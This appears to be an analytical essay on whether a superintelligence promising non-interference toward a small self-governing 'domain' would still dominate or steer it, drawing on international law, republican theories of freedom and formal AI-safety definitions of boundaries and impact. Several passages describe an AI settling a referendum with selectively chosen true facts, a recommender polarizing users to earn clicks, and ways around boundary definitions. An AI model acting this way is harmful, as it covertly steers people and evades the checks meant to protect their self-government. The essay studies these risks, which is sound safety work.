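Leaflets are harder to control because private groups send many of them. Activists in South Korea, including people who fled the North, launch balloons carrying leaflets, dollar bills and USB sticks. Parliament made this a crime in 2020, punishable by up to three years in prison, but the Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2023 as an excessive restriction on free speech. In December 2025 parliament tried again, using aviation law to ban such balloons in restricted airspace near the border.

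### What fails to carry over to a superintelligence

Non-intervention binds only states, so private groups that launch balloons cannot break it. Bayer thinks this leaves a serious gap. Elon Musk, who owns the social media platform X, endorsed politicians of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland before Germany's 2025 election. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election after a little-known candidate rose through coordinated TikTok accounts of unclear origin. Under the International Court's test, a state is responsible for private conduct of this kind only if it has "effective control" over it, and Bayer finds no evidence of such control in either case.

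A superintelligence that no government controls would fall into the same gap. Its promise to follow the rule as if it were a state would partly solve the problem, but people living on its side of the border might still launch balloons. Bayer considers whether a state must stop private interference from its territory. In 2016 Ecuador cut off Julian Assange's internet access in its London embassy after WikiLeaks published leaked emails during the American election campaign, and Milanovic has suggested that Ecuador may have felt legally obliged to do so. Bayer doubts that one disputed case can establish a duty under the non-intervention rule.

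A more promising basis is the principle that states must not knowingly let their territory be used to violate the rights of other states. Its best-known application concerned fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, and whether the principle extends to political harm is uncertain. South Korea could argue that policing every balloon launched toward North Korea is difficult and restricts free speech, but a superintelligence that runs everything on its side of the border could make only the free-speech argument.

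The domain would also have trouble enforcing the rule. A state that suffers an unlawful intervention may take otherwise unlawful steps, called countermeasures, to make the other side stop. For instance, it might suspend a trade agreement. The domain could stop selling grain to the superintelligence, but this would probably put little pressure on the superintelligence, which is unlikely to need the grain.

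The law's deepest problem is that it assumes a rough equality in the power to persuade. Wheatley thinks it remains almost impossible for an outside power to control what people in another state see and hear. Citizens of an open society can compare many sources, and in a closed society the government's own propaganda is hard to displace. This helps explain why states can tolerate so much foreign persuasion. A human government can rarely be confident that its broadcasts will swing an election.

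Wheatley's test is whether the outside power aims to leave its target no choice but to comply. He assumes that persuasion leaves the outcome open, and with human persuaders it usually does, but a superintelligence might be confident of the result. Suppose it could predict which true scenes would make each of the 6,001 decisive voters change sides. It could then settle the referendum in advance by giving voters only facts, the kind of influence international law is most willing to allow.

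## Is the mere presence of a superintelligence already interference?

In the mildest of the six situations, the million people know that the superintelligence exists, and nothing else from it reaches them. Under the Nicaragua test, this is plainly not intervention. But the superintelligence could take over the domain whenever it liked, and some philosophers think this alone would make the people there unfree.

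### The master who never gives an order

On a common view, you are free to do something if nobody interferes. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, including doors you don't want to go through. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. He takes this idea of freedom as non-domination from the Roman republic, where a slave with a kindly master was still a slave. If the master never gives an order, the slave can work, travel and marry without interference, but only with the master's permission.

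Berlin himself provided the model for an argument that needing a master's permission matters to freedom. Thomas Hobbes had held that you are unfree only if something stops you from doing what you want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) quotes a similar argument from Pettit that if freedom were only non-interference, a slave could free himself by flattering his master into leaving him alone.

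Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that you interfere with someone's choice if you remove an option, replace it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Domination requires only the power to interfere, so an employer who lets a worker voice her political opinions, but could fire her for them, dominates her without interfering.

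By these definitions, a superintelligence does not interfere merely by existing, so its presence does not break the promise. But keeping the promise does not end the domination, because the people still govern themselves only as long as the superintelligence lets them.

### Would a friendly superintelligence dominate us?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about this have asked how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that friendliness would not be enough. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

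1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere in our choices arbitrarily, meaning without our control, dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices arbitrarily.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow spends most of his effort on the fourth step. He argues that an AI acting only in our interests would still be acting arbitrarily, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Nor would it be enough for the AI to ask us what we want and carry it out, because he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must give its citizens reasons, and the citizens must be able to stop it if the reasons fail to convince them. Their last resort is to overthrow it, which nobody could do to a superintelligence.

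Suppose a superintelligence's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case strains our intuitions about freedom, but he thinks we would still be unfree because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. In his view, we would be free only if it could not act against us, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. Making the AI's motives permanent would also make permanent any mistakes it made about our interests.

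Another objection is that an AI has no will and so cannot dominate anyone. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram say this about algorithms that governments might use to apply rules, as Hamilton (2025) reports in *Digital Domination*. The objection is less plausible for a superintelligence that makes and keeps promises. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its picture of those circumstances, and a superintelligence would easily qualify.

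Luck accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and asks whether that would be so bad. Every reason Sparrow gives seems to apply equally to a good God, whom nobody could overthrow or look in the eye as an equal. Anyone who would like such a God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck revises the first to say that we should want to be free, but should still leave room for being dominated for the right reasons.

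Luck supports this with a story about two futures. In both, luxury corrupts humanity, and people decide to attack every alien civilization that might become a rival. In one, the superintelligence cannot act against human wishes, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although humanity is less free in it. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children would lose more than they gained if parents had no unchecked power over them.

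The story shows that we can have good reasons to want a power above us. But it supports the domain less than it might seem to, because the AI's readiness to step in is what justifies the domination. A superintelligence that has promised never to interfere still has the power, but has ruled out the use that would justify it. The promise could make an exception for atrocities, but then we would have to settle who decides what counts as one. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

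### Does everyone dominate everyone?

Simpson thinks Pettit's theory counts too many people as dominated. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, none of them strong enough to interfere with him alone, though any two could do it together. Simpson argues that they still dominate him, since only their goodwill keeps them from joining forces. By the same reasoning, any group of people who could overpower you together dominates you, even if they are strangers who have never thought of it.

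Simpson thinks the law can't solve this problem. Pettit relies on the state to protect individuals from one another and on the people to control the state. But a people strong enough to resist a government is also strong enough to dominate any one citizen. If Simpson is right, nobody in the domain would be free in Pettit's sense even without the superintelligence, which is only one more dominator.

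Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that strangers usually lack the power Simpson attributes to them. Suppose two neighbors would each like to attack a woman who jogs through the park, but neither could manage it alone. To attack her together, each would have to know that the other wanted to, each would have to know that the other knew this, and they would need an obvious plan. In a healthy society, even asking the other to join in would be risky. But suppose a Black customer enters a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. If they all know that the others would help throw him out, they dominate him even if they let him stay.

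This is a good answer about ordinary strangers, but a superintelligence differs from them because it needs no partner and knows what it can do. Even if Simpson were right, there would be a large difference in degree, since Pettit measures domination partly by how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. A mob in the domain would have to face the police, but the superintelligence would have almost nothing to fear.

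Another objection concerns threats that are real but very unlikely. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who maintained a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus thought it absurd that his own freedom should have increased when the general, whom he had never heard of, gave them up. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, accepts that the general made people less free, and argues that his missiles showed that safeguards were missing, such as international tracking of old weapons. Frank Lovett thinks domination requires a social relationship in which people take account of one another's actions, so he would not count the general as dominating anyone. Bryan objects that people can depend on someone they know nothing about.

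The superintelligence is harder to exclude than the general, since everyone in the domain knows about it and may plan around it. It is also harder to deal with. The safeguards Bryan recommends would work because states and international bodies are stronger than one man with missiles, but no human institution would be stronger than the superintelligence.

Gaus still seems partly right, because a power that will almost certainly never be used is less frightening than one that might be. Pettit agrees that we should worry more as interference becomes more likely, but thinks we have a separate complaint about the power itself. He distinguishes a power someone already has from one they might acquire, and thinks the latter should concern us only in proportion to its probability. A finished superintelligence would therefore dominate the domain however kind it was, but an AI laboratory that might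 build one next year would not yet do so.

### Power or inferiority?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit has misidentified what is wrong with slavery and similar relationships. He thinks the main evil is subordination, or ranking below another person. Pettit compares subordination with domination using Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted having that power, Nora would no longer be subordinate in Kolodny's sense, but Torvald would still dominate her, and only a change in the law or culture could end that.

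Kolodny holds that only natural persons can subordinate one another. He thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a collective body such as a state, although the officials behind the state may subordinate her. If his restriction also covers AIs, the superintelligence cannot subordinate anyone. But the restriction is less convincing for a superintelligence than for a state. People could easily feel inferior to a single mind that outdid them at nearly everything, and Sparrow's complaint about becoming pets seems to be about rank as well as power.

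If we drop the restriction, a promise of non-interference could do a lot to reduce subordination. The superintelligence could refuse to use its power or take satisfaction in it, and the people could help by refusing to be servile. None of this would reduce its power over them. I think that power is the more serious problem for the domain, because a parliament that felt equal to the superintelligence could still lose everything if the superintelligence changed its mind.

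### Could a treaty remove the domination?

Pettit thinks laws can end domination between citizens, so the domain might ask for a binding treaty. But a law protects Nora because courts and police will stop Torvald whatever he feels. A treaty with the superintelligence would have no such enforcement.

As Simpson explains, Pettit does not count a moral commitment as a sufficient check, because the powerful party might abandon it through malice or weakness of will. A sufficient check must remove the option of interfering, change it (for instance, by adding a penalty), or keep the powerful party from even considering it. If one side can break any check, a treaty only records that side's good intentions.

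A second superintelligence might enforce the treaty. Republicans have traditionally divided power among institutions that check one another, and two superintelligences, each able to stop the other, might leave the domain safer than one. But they could also join forces, like Simpson's masters. Lovett and Pettit concede that a few masters might very easily discover a shared wish and agree on a plan. Two superintelligences in contact could probably do so before any human noticed.

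The most promising check may be inside the superintelligence. Simpson notes that Pettit makes an exception for internal checks that disable, as a phobia does. An AI that could not bring itself to interfere would apparently meet this condition. Sparrow wonders whether something with such limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck has a good answer, which is that you presumably cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent.

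So it seems possible in principle for a superintelligence to exist beside the domain without dominating it. In practice, someone would have to build the aversion into the AI, and the AI would have to be unable to remove it. The people who govern the domain would also want some way to verify both conditions. For now, training sometimes fails to produce even the behavior that developers have written down.

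A treaty could still reduce the domination without ending it. Pettit notes that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, are sometimes enough to restrain the rich and powerful. Breaking a public treaty could damage the superintelligence's reputation with other AIs or trading partners, but this would restrain it only if it cared about their opinion.

### Silent as a law of nature

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky proposes a superintelligence that improves the world's rules and then fades into the background, which can seem to avoid the problem. In *Free to Optimize*, he explains the appeal of stable rules with an example from law. Courts follow precedent even when a judge might see a better answer, because people need to know how courts will rule to make contracts and plans. An AI that stopped making individual decisions would be predictable in the same way.

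Pettit also holds that a natural obstacle can limit what you can do without dominating you, because no agent controls it. Gravity keeps people from jumping ten feet into the air, but it doesn't make them unfree. If the superintelligence really became like gravity, the people could no longer complain that they lived as they did only with its permission.

Yudkowsky's account of free will in *Free to Optimize* supports Nesov's point that physics determines what people do without coercing them. People are part of the physical world, so physics determines the future partly through their decisions. But he imagines someone replying that an AI might look over the alternatives before you do and choose the outcome. Your future would then no longer depend on your decision in the same way. Physics doesn't compare possible futures and choose between them, even when a river floods a village.

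The reply applies only to a superintelligence that chooses its rules, or chooses to stay silent, because of what particular people will then do. One that set simple rules without looking so far ahead would be much more like physics. But even if it stayed silent, it would differ from physics as long as it could return and make an exception. Pettit's complaint would therefore apply until the superintelligence vanished, as Yudkowsky hoped it eventually would, or lost the power to return.

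### What people do once they know

The presence of a superintelligence would also change what people do, whether or not it counts as domination. Sparrow expects people to pander to it, much as dogs and cats work to please us, and to find planning harder because they worry about how it will respond. In the domain, parliament might drop a motion condemning the superintelligence even though nobody has threatened parliament. Members who fully believed the promise would have no reason to hold back, but even a small doubt might deter them when the superintelligence could end self-government in an afternoon.

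People may also stop trying if they trust a helper too much, as Yudkowsky feared. In *Free to Optimize* he considers whether a helper could pretend that it won't step in, then step in anyway when things get bad. He says this did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who each led the US central bank. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he objects that we want to steer our own lives, not just believe that we do.

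If people believed a superintelligence's sincere promise never to rescue them, they would again have a reason to build flood defenses and train doctors. But they might not believe it, because a superintelligence considerate enough to make the promise may seem too considerate to let a plague kill half of them. Yudkowsky's evidence is also only an observation about some children with large trust funds, and he adds that not every overhelped child turns out badly. We can't infer from it how a whole society would react.

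A superintelligence's superior work can discourage people even if they expect no rescue. Suppose a chemist in the domain is considering a ten-year search for a better battery and thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the superintelligence's design will leak across the border. By her estimate, the chance that it leaks before she finishes is about 65 percent. She may reasonably choose another project, and the domain could lose much of its research this way even if no design ever leaks.

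None of this is interference by Pettit's definition, because the superintelligence has not removed, replaced or misrepresented any of the chemist's options. It is still influence, though, and it could change the domain more than a film or a radio broadcast would. The superintelligence could reduce the uncertainty by announcing how it would respond to events such as a plague or a hostile vote in parliament, and then always keeping to what it said. People could then plan around it as they plan around the courts, but the announcement would itself be a message from across the border.

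## Can interference be defined by what crosses the border?

Announcements about plagues or hostile votes cross the border, and so do films, answers and machine parts. If the promise not to interfere only limited what may cross, nobody would have to judge the superintelligence's motives or power. Computer scientists have been writing rules of this kind since the 1970s, often to keep military secrets from people without clearance.

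### Changing nothing that anyone can see

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a system that several groups of people use. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. To test this, list every command that anyone gives the system, in order, and call the list *w*. Then delete the commands of the first group, G, which leaves a shorter list, *w*∖G. Run the system on both lists from the same starting state. G does not interfere with the second group if, for every possible list *w* and every member *u* of the second group,

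see(*u*, *w*) = see(*u*, *w*∖G)

where see(*u*, *w*) is what the system shows *u* after the commands in *w*.

Goguen and Meseguer intended the definition to cover systems run entirely by hand as well as computers, so we can apply it to the domain. Let G be the superintelligence and the second group be the million people. A member of parliament asks about the dam, the superintelligence answers, and she reads the answer. If we delete the superintelligence's action, she has nothing to read. One such case violates the condition. The film and the machine parts also violate it, as would a new tower whose lights people can see from a hill at night.

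To satisfy the condition, the superintelligence would have to be "invisible", Goguen and Meseguer's word for users who can see without being seen. Both runs begin from the same state, so the people could keep what they already knew about the superintelligence when the promise began, but they could never find out whether it was still there.

The condition is also lax. The superintelligence could secretly read every letter in the domain, because doing so changes nothing that the people see. Goguen and Meseguer define a stricter condition, isolation, under which nothing flows in either direction. An isolated superintelligence would not know if a plague had broken out in the domain.

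One looser version, channel control, lets two groups affect each other only through a named set of commands. Another, the conditional version, forbids effects except in stated circumstances, such as when someone has authorized the command. The conditional version could express consent-gated contact quite precisely, by requiring that the superintelligence's messages change nothing anyone sees unless someone has just asked it a question. But once someone has asked, the rule doesn't limit what comes through.

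### Counting bits

*Belief in Information Flow* points out this gap in computer security, where many rules either forbid any flow of secrets or allow any amount through an approved channel. One compromise is to cap the flow at a certain number of bits. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) describes such measures as a way to tolerate the small leaks that practical systems need. Even a login screen leaks a little, because someone who guesses wrong can rule out that password.

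A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A leak is usually measured as the uncertainty someone had before a message minus the uncertainty they have after it. If the member of parliament has no idea whether the superintelligence favors the dam, a plain "yes" gives her one bit.

A cap on the number of bits crossing the border would be easy to state, but it wouldn't reliably protect the domain's self-government. A digital copy of the film runs to billions of bits, most of which describe things like the color of the sky. Sending a separate yes or no to each of the 6,001 decisive voters in the referendum takes only 6,001 bits, less than a page of text, and could decide the result. A single bit broadcast to everyone might also decide it, if enough people trusted the superintelligence's opinion on self-government. Smith insists that a measure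 of leakage is useful only if it provides the right security guarantees. A count of bits doesn't provide them here, because it doesn't indicate how much of the domain's self-government is at risk.

*Belief in Information Flow* proposes measuring how accurate an observer's beliefs become, instead of how certain. The difference matters for lies, since a forged video can make voters more certain and less accurate. But measuring accuracy doesn't help with an honest answer about the dam, which could make the member of parliament's beliefs more accurate and still decide her vote.

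### The boundary as a Markov blanket

Critch's idea of a boundary tries to distinguish ways of getting in. In October 2022 he gave it a mathematical form that divides the state of the world at each moment *t* into four parts. For the domain, they might be:

- Vₜ, the interior, which he calls the viscera: what people think and what parliament is planning.
- Aₜ, the active part of the boundary, which the interior mostly controls: what people say, do and send out.
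- Pₜ, the passive part of the boundary, which the environment mostly controls: what people see, hear and receive.
- Eₜ, the environment: the superintelligence and everything else outside.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. Critch's blanket is directed, because influence should leave through the active part and enter through the passive part. Real boundaries are never perfect, so he measures how much gets in some other way:

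Infil(φ) = Agg over *t* ≥ 0 of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

φ is a probability distribution over histories of the world, and Agg combines the values at all moments into one number, for example by averaging them. I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits you learn about X from Y when you already know Z. Infiltration measures how much knowing about the outside world helps you predict what the domain will think and do next, when you already know its present state and everything it is sensing.

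Under this formula, a persuasive film doesn't count as infiltration, even if it is irresistible. Suppose the superintelligence tosses a fair coin to choose between a film in favor of emigrating and a film in favor of staying, and a viewer always ends up wanting what her film recommends. If you didn't know which film she had seen, learning the result of the coin toss would give you one bit of information about what she will want. But the formula takes Pₜ as known, and Pₜ includes the film she sees. Given that, learning the result gives you no more information about what she will want, so infiltration is zero.

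Now suppose the superintelligence uses the coin toss to choose between two odorless gases with the same effects as the films. If nothing in Pₜ records which gas she breathed, the coin toss again gives you one bit of information about what she will want, but this time infiltration is one bit. The formula separates influence that comes through the senses from influence that bypasses them, regardless of how powerful either is.

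Critch's full account has another condition, under which some messages might count as violations. The environment must not destroy the rule by which a living system makes decisions. In his example, a single-celled organism opens its membrane to exchange DNA in a way that leaves another free to decide whether to open up too, so the crossing violates nothing. A film that left viewers unable to think would presumably be a violation, but one that got a predictable result from their usual way of thinking would not. Critch is stricter in a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, where he says that an AI must not reduce people's autonomy to correct it by messing with their perceptions, actions or thoughts. The infiltration formula cannot detect tampering with perceptions, because it takes them as given.

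He also defines exfiltration, which measures how much of the interior leaks out other than through what people say and do. Reading minds would count, and it may matter more for a superintelligence than for any human neighbor. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), an interview with Dalrymple (known online as davidad), the interviewer remarks that other agents are sovereign from your point of view only while you lack information about their internal state. If you could scan someone's brain in detail and simulate it, the boundary would mean little. A superintelligence that knew viewers this well could send ordinary-looking films through ordinary channels and still know what each viewer would do.

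### Dalrymple's seven verdicts

Dalrymple defines piercing a boundary by comparing two causal models of the world. In the simplified model, the outside can affect a person only in the usual ways, such as through hearing. The other model has the same variables but allows any causal link across the boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the simplified model predict worse, relative to the other model, than it would have without the action. This is close to Critch's infiltration, which also measures the gain from allowing extra links from outside. Dalrymple adds a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which requires a baseline.

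In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, a reader asked about seven cases, and Dalrymple answered them all.

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speech that distracts someone | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the normal flow of information through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources without touching them | Almost surely not | An AI would need separate goals, such as providing food and clean water |
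| Keeping a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help is not a counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | The model expects people to be able to walk to nearby streets |
| Giving someone free food that they would have bought | Probably not | They still have the usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of an advertisement they just saw | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency that the trader did not corrupt |
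| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether its effect resembles that of normal human contact |

Under Dalrymple's definition, someone could starve with their boundary intact, and he agrees that protecting boundaries is only part of safety. A promise based on this definition would let the superintelligence divert every river that flows into the domain, unless the promise also mentioned water. It would also let the superintelligence withhold a cure for a disease, though another reader asked whether this is still true when the disease is about to violate the boundary.

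The last two verdicts depend on who created the weakness. A trader may have affected the buyer's mind if he made the advertisement himself, but not if he only took advantage of someone else's. If the superintelligence showed people the film and then offered them a bad deal on a house across the border, it would have both created the weakness and taken advantage of it.

Dalrymple calls advertising a weak point of the concept. An advertisement more powerful than anything people have encountered would pierce the boundary, but he thinks existing advertising is already pretty bad. The definition treats whatever is normal as acceptable, so a superintelligence could match the most manipulative human advertiser without breaking the promise. It could also gradually change what is normal.

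He thinks that protecting people from psychological harm, including superhuman persuasion, therefore needs additional rules. His simplest suggestion is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Isolated AIs of roughly human ability would examine each action the superhuman system proposed and could reject any they could interpret as a meaningful message. This would stop both the film and the answer about the dam. It might not stop a shipment of machine parts whose design taught engineers something, or a message too subtle for the supervisors to notice. One reader replied that a ban was probably not a realistic option, because countries and companies already use AI as a weapon in economic competition. That is a serious problem for a law, but less of one if a superintelligence voluntarily promises not to communicate.

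### Removing the reason to change minds

Critch and Dalrymple both ask how an influence enters the domain. Asking instead whether the AI gains anything by changing people's minds comes closer to a test for steering.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies this with causal influence diagrams, which are diagrams of causes and effects whose points are an AI's decisions, its rewards and other facts about the world. An AI can have an instrumental control incentive over a fact, meaning that controlling the fact is a means of getting more reward, only if a chain of arrows runs from the AI's decision through that fact to its reward. Carroll and colleagues' test for an incentive to manipulate people looks for the same kind of chain.

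Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. It recommends one post on Monday and another on Tuesday to a woman with moderate views. She clicks on a balanced post half the time, so two balanced posts earn an average of 1.0 clicks. She clicks on an angry post only 40 percent of the time on Monday, but reading it makes her angrier, and on Tuesday she clicks on another angry post 90 percent of the time. Two angry posts therefore earn an average of 1.3 clicks.

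We can test whether the system has an incentive to change her opinion by supposing that it still shows the angry post on Monday, but her opinion stays as a balanced post would have left it. The best choice for Tuesday is then a balanced post, and the expected total falls to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 clicks. The other 0.4 clicks came from changing her opinion, so the system has an incentive to change it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation by Evans and colleagues in which an algorithm learned this strategy, polarizing users with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more often.

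Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system would then get no reward for changing the user's opinion. It might still do so by accident, because their definition does not cover side effects. There is a similar difference between influence and steering when the brother next door grumbles about his roof.

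The analysis works only if the diagram is correct. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn that people often assume a diagram without much justification, and propose experiments to find the right one. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that runs right for cheese will learn to run left if we keep putting the cheese there, whereas a rock blocking a pipe will not move if the pipe gets wider.

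The same test could help with the dam. Suppose the three reasons would have turned the member of parliament against the dam. If the superintelligence would then have given her different ones, it chose its reasons to get a particular decision. The film cannot adapt, but Kenton and colleagues say that we often need to include the process that created a system. The process that selected the film would have picked other scenes if viewers had responded differently.

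### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize the idea of rewarding predicted clicks. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want from it and easy to cause harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train an AI to maximize only those effects of its actions that do not run through the delicate part.

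To do this, the designers choose a default action and estimate what state the delicate part would be in if the AI took that action. They score every other action as though the delicate part would be in that same state. In the two-day example, if the default is a balanced post, the angry post on Monday scores 0.9 and the balanced post scores 1.0. The AI now chooses the balanced post, even though two angry posts would get more clicks.

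Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a tiny simulated world. An AI must reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The long path earns 1 point and the short one earns 10. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An AI with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because it is scored as if the person were still in the way. But if a random action happens to push the person in, the AI then takes the short path. In the domain, such an AI would not persuade farmers to emigrate to get their land, but it might take the land if they left because of something it had done by accident.

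The researchers' second test simulated ten types of users and ten types of articles, with users growing more interested in whatever topics they saw. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the change in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences drifted even when the system chose articles at random, and accurate recommendations made them drift faster.

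The method therefore protects people only if their beliefs are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and face influences that pull in many directions. That is much less reassuring when one of those influences is a superintelligence, because its casual remarks could shift opinion more than a human government's whole campaign, even if it gained nothing from the shift.

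A bigger difficulty is that some actions are supposed to work by changing beliefs. An answer about the dam is useful because it changes what the member of parliament thinks. If everything she believes is delicate, a superintelligence rewarded for being useful to her has no reason to answer. Its designers could reward accuracy instead, but they would still have to decide how to score an answer that is accurate but incomplete.

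### Evasion and the choice of variables

One reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* suspects that every precise boundary either leaves easy ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing it, or is so wide that other people must pierce it all the time. Critch's infiltration formula has the first problem, since it allows an irresistible film. Noninterference has the second, since it forbids a light on a hill. Another reader correctly objected that nobody had shown that every possible definition must fail, but none of the definitions here avoids both problems.

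A third reader imagined someone who wants to hurt a man named Steve without piercing his boundary. This person could create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, without telling Steve. The definition could add a rule against this, but a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find another way that no human had foreseen. This is a strong objection to relying on a boundary for protection against a hostile AI. It is weaker when a superintelligence has promised to respect the boundary and sincerely wants to keep that promise, because it has no reason to search for loopholes. It could still exploit one by accident while pursuing some other goal.

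A reader pointed out that viruses generally enter a cell because it lets them in, as it does nutrients, not by forcing their way through the membrane. The reader could not see how to tell the two apart without mentioning what the cell prefers. The same problem arises with the film, which viewers choose to watch, and with surgery, where a patient may agree to a deep cut. Dalrymple says that without some protocol for consent, an overzealous protector might stop the surgeon's blade.

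The verdict also depends on which variables we choose. With the two irresistible films, infiltration was zero because Pₜ included everything people see. Suppose we instead define the passive part as the domain's ports, post offices and telephone lines, and count people's eyes as part of the interior, so that the film reaches people without passing through the passive part. If we can learn nothing about which film was showing from the state of the passive part, infiltration is now one bit, even though only our description of the boundary has changed. Farquhar and colleagues have a similar problem, and admit that it is unclear how to divide up the real world and that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

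A society has no obvious membrane, as a cell does. A reader of the interview with Dalrymple suggested that people may have to choose the boundaries of communities according to preference, and that local law and custom already set many of them. The domain's parliament could publish a list of channels through which it accepts contact, and anything that arrived another way would count as interference. That would settle whether the screen counts as interference, but not whether what the superintelligence says through a listed channel does. The superintelligence's messages could also influence which channels parliament puts on the list.

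## Interference compared with what?

Dalrymple's test for piercing a boundary compares an action's effects with what would have happened otherwise. Other accounts of interference make the same comparison implicitly. Goguen and Meseguer's test reruns the system without the superintelligence's commands. Pettit says you interfere with someone if you remove one of their options, which assumes we know what options they had before. A promise of non-interference therefore needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether an action counts as interference.

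### Four baselines for one referendum

Suppose 51 percent of voters favor self-government on the day the superintelligence makes its promise. For the next five years, it shows its film of life across the border. The domain then holds a referendum, and 46 percent vote to keep self-government. Suppose also that we somehow know how the vote would have gone in other circumstances.

| Baseline | Vote for self-government | Loss due to the AI |
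|---|---|---|
| Starting state: voters keep the views they had on the day of the promise | 51% | 5 points |
| Natural shifts: the AI exists but does nothing for the five years | 49% | 3 points |
| Silence from now on: the AI does nothing from the day before the vote | 46% | None |
| The AI never existed | 54% | 8 points |

If we compare the vote with opinion five years earlier, the superintelligence made self-government lose its majority. If we compare it with how opinion would have shifted naturally, the film moved some votes, but self-government would have lost anyway. If we compare it with a world where the superintelligence never existed, self-government would have won easily, and most of the damage came from people knowing about the superintelligence, not from the film.

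Computer scientists have studied these baselines because they want AI systems to do a job without disturbing everything around them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests several in small simulated worlds. In one, an AI has to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the AI loses points for any irreversible departure from the starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it and that can't be undone. A superintelligence that used this baseline would have to stop voters from changing their own minds. Carroll and colleagues note in their work on manipulation that many such changes are good, for instance when the news keeps someone well informed.

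The natural-shifts baseline avoids this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It fails in another of the simulated worlds, where a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and the AI earns a reward for rescuing it. The AI takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the AI had done nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that an AI with this baseline tries to reverse its effects without considering the harm this may do. Suppose the superintelligence answers a question about river levels, and its answer saves a village from a flood. The villagers' survival is now a departure from the baseline, so an AI that wanted to minimize its influence would have a reason to let the next flood kill them.

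Yet undoing your own effects is sometimes right. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), whether an effect should be undone depends on whether it was part of the task. In the human-governed domain, the nearest equivalent is whether people asked for the effect. The villagers wanted to survive, but nobody asked for the battery design that leaked across the border. Even so, the superintelligence could hardly make people forget the design without interfering again.

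A baseline of silence from now on compares each act with doing nothing at that moment. The AI then has no reason to put the vase back on the belt, but it may also have no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an AI that accelerates toward a crossing where a pedestrian is walking. Even if the AI is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, it has no further reason to brake, because doing nothing now means driving on. Similarly, suppose the superintelligence tells the member of parliament that the dam is safe and discovers a mistake a year later. Under this baseline, warning her might count as interference, while keeping quiet does not.

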